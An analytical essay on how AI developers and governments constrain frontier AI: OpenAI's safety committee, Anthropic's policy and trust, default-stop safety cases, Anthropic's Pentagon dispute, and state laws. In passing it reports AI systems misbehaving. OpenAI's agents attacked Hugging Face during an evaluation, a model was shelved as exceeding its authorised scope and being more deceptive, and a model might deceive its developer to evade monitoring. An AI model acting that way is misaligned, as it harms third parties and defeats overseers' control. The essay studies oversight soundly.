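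The stated reason matters for vetoes because a board can't veto what it doesn't know about. Helen Toner, another of the four directors, said in a May 2024 interview that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, responded that the law firm had found that safety concerns did not prompt the dismissal. Both statements can be true, since a board may stop trusting what it is told without thinking any particular product is dangerous.

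### A committee with power over releases

The dismissal and Altman's return also started OpenAI's restructuring, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that OpenAI changed its plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The new plan was to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and keep it under the nonprofit's control.

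In October 2025, the two attorneys general agreed not to object to this recapitalization after securing conditions. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On paper, this removes the loss of 6 from the directors' calculation.

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board, has the most direct veto. It can require safeguards, and it can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI also requires the company and the nonprofit to make a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

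A committee with a discretionary veto doesn't have to wait for a model to reach a threshold, as it would under an if-then commitment. It can act on a danger that nobody foresaw, or when the company has set a threshold too high. But because the veto is discretionary, outsiders can't tell when the committee should have used it, and the committee breaks no promise if it lets a dangerous model through.

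The agreements are less clear about training. They give the committee oversight of both development and deployment, but the only thing they mention halting is a release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, when there was no release to halt. The committee's approval right may well cover training and testing too, but that depends on the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a compliance review by two advocacy groups that had criticised the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security".

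The committee has made some use of its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had "sort of formally requested" a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

This counts against the view of Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But Kolter's testimony doesn't establish how much the delays burdened the company. If each lasted a few days, the company had little reason to resist, and the committee still doesn't know whether the company would accept a more burdensome request.

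### Who can hold OpenAI to the conditions

Ending OpenAI's agreement with California requires the written consent of both sides, so OpenAI can't cancel it unilaterally. This makes the agreement harder to undo than a policy that a company's own board can amend. The attorney general resembles the third party in Schelling's example, with whom a house buyer bets that he won't pay more than a set price.

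The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. Changes to the committee's authority also require advance notice, but with no minimum period. If OpenAI amends the contract behind the committee's approval right, it only has to send the attorney general the new version promptly. OpenAI could therefore weaken that right before the attorney general sees the amendment, unless the amendment also counts as a change to the committee's authority.

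Notice does not give an attorney general a veto, so one who objected would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. The agreement sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, both attorneys general made their decision not to object depend on the conditions and reserved the right to go to court. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, told Obsolete that the committee's powers and the rule about considering only the mission were the restructuring's "silver linings".

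California also has something to lose. The memorandum records that OpenAI provides thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars of economic impact a year in the state, and OpenAI's first undertaking is to keep its headquarters there. The attorney general would not necessarily go easy on the company, but a dispute would set the state against a large employer that had just agreed to stay.

Unlike that buyer, OpenAI has put up no money that it would lose by breaking its commitments. The California agreement sets no fine and requires no bond or escrow (money held by a third party until the conditions are met). Anthropic's policy includes none of these either.

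### What the committee gets to hear

Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He may attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get about safety and security. These rights are generous, but they cover only information that has already reached the directors.

Some warnings may never get that far. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the Hugging Face attack because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, no extra security followed.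 An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee.

A committee can gather its own information if it has staff. The members of OpenAI's committee are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the same trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked about safety research and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The critics took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't regard the nonprofit as a supervisor, but it is reasonable for the company to do most of the safety research.

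The nonprofit could demand more help. Under the California agreement, the company must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board has the last word if they disagree. But in September 2026 the two boards had the same members apart from Kolter, so directors who overruled the company would mostly be overruling themselves. Altman, the chief executive, sits on both boards and therefore belongs to the body that the committee answers to.

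The attorneys general foresaw part of this problem and required OpenAI to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, within a year of the recapitalization. By September, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named one. That summer it had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. A second separate director would give Kolter an ally but leave most of the overlap between the boards in place.

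### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic divides the power to refuse between an employee and an outside trust. The employee is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the company's safety policy and approves decisions about developing and deploying models. The officer and the chief executive must both approve each Risk Report. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, they also make "the ultimate determination" on any plans that follow from the report.

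On paper, the officer can block the chief executive, but the policy has no rule on who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can do both, they can replace an officer who uses the veto with a more accommodating one. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, decides how to interpret it and receives reports of violations. One person with all these duties will know the policy very well, but can also avoid an awkward refusal by reading a rule loosely or proposing a new one.

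Anthropic provides some protection against this. Staff can report a suspected breach to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report unredacted. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance did. Anthropic cut the number because some material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves fewer people able to notice a bad argument.

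The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from the company's daily business. When Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees had no financial stake in the company, elected their own successors and would in time choose a majority of its directors. Choosing directors gives the trustees only slow influence over the board, because a director's term lasts much longer than the few days a company may have to decide on a release.

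The trust has little direct power over releases. For most Risk Reports, the officer and the chief executive decide first and then inform the board and the trust. A report needs approval from both bodies only when a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role was major, and executives could try to avoid a vote by presenting the argument as minor.

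Since version 3.2, from April 2026, the trustees can demand an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly and get their approval for its choice of reviewers. The approval requirement is an improvement, because Anthropic could otherwise choose lenient reviewers. But reviewers have 30 days to comment after receiving a report, and the company doesn't have to wait for their comments. Anthropic says it wants to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the trust consider the report.

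Anthropic's board can change any of this. The chief executive and the officer propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The trustees can object, but their objection doesn't block the change.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | Can halt releases; has an approval right over other safety matters in an unpublished contract | Must approve Risk Reports and relevant model decisions | Must approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, and the choice of external reviewers |
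| Who chooses the members | The nonprofit's board | No rule in the policy | The existing trustees |
| Information | The chair receives what the company's directors receive | Draft reports, internal feedback and complaints from staff | Finished Risk Reports and regular briefings |
| Who can change the power | The nonprofit, after notifying California | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | For powers under the policy, Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust |

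OpenAI's committee has a stronger veto than Anthropic's trustees, and an outside official oversees the committee. The trustees are more independent of the people they supervise, since most of OpenAI's nonprofit directors also run the company. Neither arrangement has faced a reaction like the one in November 2023.

### If the companies sell shares to the public

Both companies have been preparing to list on the stock market. Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027 or sooner, and asks the company to confirm that the nonprofit would keep its powers after listing.

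In the California agreement, the nonprofit's control depends on a special class of shares, called Class N, which a stock market listing would not cancel. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to issue more of these shares, to harm their rights disproportionately or, with some exceptions, to create other shares that carry a vote on directors. However, the nonprofit's board may give up its Class N shares, and its members would be making that decision while also directing a company about to sell its stock. The committee's approval right rests on the unpublished contract, so the public can't tell how a listing would affect it.

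Anthropic's policy does not cover a public listing. When the company set up its trust, it allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies, selling shares to the public would change who those shareholders are. Many scattered investors may find it harder to form a supermajority than a few early backers would, which could protect the trust, but public investors may also care less about the mission.

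A stock market listing would make the financial cost of a refusal visible at either company. If a committee halts a release today, only insiders can estimate the delayed revenue. After a listing, the committee and every employee who owns stock could see the share price fall the same afternoon. OpenAI's directors would still have to ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions, but that would be harder with colleagues talking about the loss.

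### Stopping unless someone approves

A veto requires somebody to step in. Not For Private Gain's reconstruction of the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, based on OpenAI's disclosures, shows how work can continue when nobody does. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack began that same week.

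A default stop reverses this arrangement, so that work ends unless someone approves it. If the responsible person doesn't act because they are busy, unsure or reluctant to upset colleagues, the work doesn't go ahead. The team that wants a run also has to show that it is safe enough, whereas under the usual arrangement someone who wants to halt it has to show that it is dangerous, often with poor evidence.

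OpenAI moved towards default stops in stages during 2026. In August it introduced a rule for alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the responsible teams had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The rule applied only once the monitors had noticed something. The system aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, so a model might keep working for about an hour after that point before the pause.

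The guidelines that OpenAI published on 28 September start earlier, with the safety case that a team should prepare before a run can continue. According to 卜's Chinese account of the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the safety case should cover how the team trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A colleague then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The team should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if it later discovers a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw.

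The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a high-priority alert goes unacknowledged past its deadline, the run should pause automatically. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that leaders responsible for a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Of all these arrangements, this is the closest to staking money, though the leaders, not the company, would bear the loss from a failure.

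If reviewers judge independently, giving each one a veto makes a company much more likely to stop a dangerous run than a majority vote would. Suppose a run is too dangerous to continue and each of three reviewers has a 50 percent chance of recognising this and refusing. At least one will refuse 87.5 percent of the time, but a majority will refuse only 50 percent of the time. Vetoes also stop more safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5 percent of safe runs, individual vetoes stop about 14 percent of them and a majority vote stops less than 1 percent.

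OpenAI's reviewers are unlikely to be that independent. They are all senior staff at the same company, and they read the same document from the team that wants the run. If they always reached the same conclusion, three vetoes would catch no more dangerous runs than one. A dissent report helps because it gives them a second source. A reviewer from outside the management chain would help more, and the guidelines do give the Safety and Security Committee access to safety cases, but access is not a veto. In its November description of the process, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be" reviewed with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee.

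In September OpenAI presented the guidelines as things that companies should do and that it was starting to put into practice. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which models act as agents must now have an approved safety case, and that models stop producing output if the system that checks for approval fails. Mowshowitz had written in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines might not be enough but would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully carried them out.

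A default stop works best against neglect and much less well against leaders who want to go ahead, because they can approve the work. People will press reviewers to sign when a valuable run is waiting, and approval may become routine if nearly every case passes. It would help to know how many safety cases OpenAI's reviewers have rejected and whether any of them covered a commercially important run.

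The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is not quite such a case. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that the model exceeded its authorised scope and was more deceptive than its predecessor. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. Customers would probably have disliked the model too, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to shelve it. The reviewers' power will matter most when a model is dangerous to other people but appealing to its customers.

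Anthropic's Risk Reports don't work as a default stop, because the company publishes them every three to six months rather than before each release, and models can go into use in between. If Anthropic starts using a much riskier model internally, it has 30 days from recognising this to publish an analysis. In the next Risk Report, it must then explain how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant decisions, but the fuller argument for safety can come after the model is in use.

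## Refusing a government customer

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused. The dispute shows what one developer did when a government threatened it over a promise, and how far the courts then protected it. It doesn't test an if-then commitment, because no model had reached a capability threshold and nobody was asking for a pause.

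### Two limits and a deadline

The fullest public account of the facts is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for the military than for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons operate without human involvement.

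That autumn the Pentagon wanted Claude for a new internal platform. It asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic didn't accept the clause by then, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in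 good conscience" agree.

A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told every contractor, supplier and partner of the military to end all business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The government did not carry out its other threat, to compel Anthropic to supply the model.

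### Who decides what the military may do

The government's main argument is that voters elect a president to command the military within the law, and a supplier that sets its own limits on lawful uses takes over part of that job. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesman said that it wanted neither of the disputed uses and noted that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. If that is right, the limits don't prevent anything the Pentagon wants to do, but they still subject the military to a company's terms.

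The government also doubted that it could rely on Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception, which could be impossible in combat. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the executive's questions made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military can't base its plans on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses.

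Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not be enough. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also gave the district court unrebutted evidence that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

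The objection about authority is serious because Amodei answers to no voters, and people who like these two limits might dislike the ones another chief executive would choose. It is much weaker when the supplier offers to leave, because the Pentagon then keeps all its authority and loses one product. The objection is strongest when nobody else makes a comparable model, because a refusal would then decide what the military could do, even if the supplier left. That is also when a refusal would protect the public most.

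The two sides also describe the limits differently. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those exclusions are much wider than the two in the court record. If Michael's description is accurate, the terms would interfere with a good deal of ordinary military work.

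### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. It won one case and lost the other, so reports that the designation was unlawful and reports that Anthropic is blacklisted can both be right.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law in her case, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. The government dropped the memo's central claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". Lin concluded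 that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no proper chance to respond.

Lin also considered it inconsistent for the government to threaten to compel Anthropic's services as essential to national security while calling the company a national security danger. That conclusion seems hasty, since a government might worry most about an unreliable supplier when it badly needs the product. But that worry would not explain why the measures also covered agencies with no national security role and contractors' unrelated civilian business.

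The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. As Bot Mutiny recounts, this designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the Act requires no bad motive and that the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic might be unable to change an installed model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority also relied on Claude's refusal of some requests at a federal health agency in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government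 to fix the problem.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covered deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation.

| Measure | What it did | Status on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
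| Trump's order to federal agencies | Told them all to stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin ruled it unlawful and barred the agencies involved from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order to military contractors | Banned any business with Anthropic, even civilian work | Lin ruled that he had no authority to issue it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | Lin set it aside |
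| Designation under the 2018 law | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Anthropic is still designated a supply chain risk. Contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but can use it in other work, and other agencies can buy it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government only had to win once to create risks for everyone involved.

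On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

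### What the courts protect

The two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic's public criticism. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects that criticism, but found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. If the D.C. Circuit's reading prevails, a company can publicly argue for a safety limit but still face a designation for insisting on it. In November, Michael said Anthropic was a risk "just because" it wouldn't do what the Pentagon needed, which fits that reading.

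Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else. Courts can reduce the punishment for a refusal, sometimes to little more than losing the customer, but they can't make the customer accept the limit.

Courts can also be slow. Lin's first order came 27 days after the president's, which is fast for a court, but by then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war. A smaller developer with one main customer could go out of business while waiting for a ruling in its favour.

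In October, 17 former national security officials asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. They argued that no company can keep a commitment to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Their argument seems right about limits on what the Pentagon may do with a model. It applies less clearly to most safety commitments, such as protecting a model's weights, which a military customer would probably welcome.

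### What the Pentagon could get elsewhere

Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of two uses, at least on paper. It would have kept the military from those uses altogether only if every other capable supplier had also refused. Hegseth told Amodei at their meeting that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater", though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic, in its classified systems.

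Under Hegseth's January instruction, all these suppliers should have had to accept the "any lawful use" clause. A supplier can accept it and still train its model to refuse some requests, so a rival's acceptance doesn't show that its model would do everything Claude's terms ruled out. But a supplier that accepts the clause has no contractual right to object to a lawful use.

The Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. If each of eight companies independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all eight would refuse is about 0.4 percent. Replacing Claude also doesn't solve the problem of unreliability. If Anthropic was right that current models can't safely run weapons, a rival's model may be no better, and a supplier that never raised the problem may be less likely to warn about it.

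The refusal probably achieved more by drawing attention to the issue. The Pentagon said publicly that it wanted neither use. It can still change its mind, but critics could then cite that statement against it. According to Clearinghouse's docket, employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, so some staff at competing suppliers objected to how the government had treated it.

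The Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. According to Freedom Bunker, it used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. Anthropic never agreed to drop its two limits, but nobody outside the government can easily tell whether the Pentagon followed them during that time. The limits exist only in the contract, and the district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

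### Why Anthropic could hold out

Anthropic's narrow limits made it easier to hold out. The company had given up most of its restrictions, and the Pentagon had worked under the remaining two for about two years while granting it a top secret clearance. Giving in would also have been obvious, because it meant accepting the new clause, whereas it can be unclear whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

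The contract also helped Anthropic hold firm, because the limits would stay in place unless Anthropic signed something to remove them. A developer that has promised to pause has this advantage only if its work stops by default.

Amodei had also made it harder to back down. In January he published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on AI-enabled abuses by governments, including surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he gave the New York Times an interview about them. Schelling describes union leaders committing themselves to a wage demand in much the same way. But by Lin's account, this publicity also provoked the punishment. A company that refuses quietly might face a milder response, but it would lose less face by giving in.

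The court rulings and customer loyalty came after Anthropic's refusal on 26 February, so they can explain that decision only to the extent that Anthropic expected them. They help explain why it could keep refusing. Most of its business came from other customers, and Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude alongside greater caution among contractors. Parts of the government also wanted to keep working with Anthropic. In April, senior White House officials talked with Amodei about Mythos, Anthropic's new model for cybersecurity work, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

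Anthropic stood to lose much more than the contract, which was worth at most $200 million. It told the court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its defense-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. This is Anthropic's own estimate, and the injunction prevented much of the loss. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract did switch to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

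Investors were not deterred for long, if at all. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and its shares closed 17 percent above the offer price that day. The $200 million Pentagon contract was worth about a quarter of one percent of that sum. A company of that size can afford to lose such a customer, but a start-up with the same principles might not survive the loss.

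### The promise dropped the same week

Anthropic's revised safety policy, which dropped the company's unconditional promise to pause, took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Nobody has shown that either event caused the other, but the same leaders kept one promise under severe pressure in the week they withdrew another.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it argued that a company that stops alone achieves little, but it did not let that argument decide its dispute with the Pentagon. The two positions can be consistent. A company may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong even if others will do it, and may also think that falling behind would leave it unable to make AI safer. But this reasoning depends heavily on the company's own judgment of which acts are wrong in themselves.

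Keeping the two limits also put less at risk than a long pause would. It endangered one customer and some related business, while a pause would threaten the models on which the whole company depends. Anthropic's conduct towards the Pentagon is good evidence that it will give up revenue, and even accept a fight with the government, to keep a narrow limit on how customers use its models. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop building a more capable model while its competitors carried on.

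## Laws that bind developers

A developer can rewrite its own safety policy, and if it breaks the policy it may lose only some goodwill. A legislature can add a penalty that the developer cannot cancel. Lawmakers have tried two designs. In one, the developer writes its own policy and the law requires it to follow that policy. In the other, the law sets the threshold, or the result the developer must achieve.

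Suppose a developer promises in its policy to withhold any model that would give a novice more than a 10 percent chance of making a catastrophic weapon, and its newest model would give a 12 percent chance. If the law only requires the developer to follow its policy, it can raise the limit to 15 percent and then release the model lawfully. If the statute itself sets the 10 percent limit, the developer has to improve its safeguards, wait, or persuade the legislature to raise the limit. In both cases the developer probably runs the test that produces the 12 percent figure, so it keeps a good deal of control.

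The designs also differ in how they treat competitors. A law that enforces the policies developers write for themselves binds a careful developer more tightly than a careless one, because the careful one has promised more, while a limit written into the statute is the same for every developer it covers.

American states have chosen to hold developers to their own written commitments. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts.

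### SB 53, step by step

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these larger developers must publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including their capability thresholds, their safeguards, their use of outside assessors and the risks of using their models internally. They must describe their thresholds but can choose where to set them, and nothing on the list requires them to promise to halt.

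SB 53 requires the companies it covers to "implement" and "comply with" their frameworks, which turns the voluntary promises in them into legal duties. A company can keep a more ambitious policy in a separate document, which SB 53 does not oblige it to follow. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That defence covers only statements, so a company that breaks its framework through an honest mistake has still broken the law.

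When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

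The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents therefore did not clearly trigger the duty to report, since it is not known to have injured anyone.

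A company can amend its framework whenever it wants. If the change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, which no official has to approve. On a literal reading, a developer could raise its limit on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its reasons three weeks later. A court might decide that the old version binds the company until the new one is public, but the statute doesn't settle this.

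Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) confirms that the public cannot. Employees who work on these risks can report a breach to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. This protection, which the Seoul commitments lacked, covers staff who report a broken promise, because failing to follow the framework is a breach.

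SB 53 partly limits the marginal-risk argument. A developer may disregard the danger of information that people could get elsewhere in much the same form, but only if the other source is not a foundation model, the kind of general AI model that the law covers. The developer can therefore point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. However, the law enforces a developer's framework as written, including any escape clause about rivals.

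SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and the federal government. If Anthropic had promised in its framework to keep a safeguard that the Pentagon wanted removed, the law would have given the company little help in keeping that promise once it signed a contract requiring the removal.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it. It barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that removed the bar on deployment. The amendments also brought the act close to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's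 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Before any developer had to comply, the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million, down from $30 million. A developer can't amend a statute by itself, as it can its own policy, but a legislature can weaken the law before developers have to comply.

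New York still requires more than California in some ways. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject and to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day. This requirement resembles a licence, but the bill gives the office no power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous.

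On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and cover the developer's compliance with the act's rules on frameworks, so a company can pass by following an undemanding framework. Failing to have an audit carries the same fine as any other violation.

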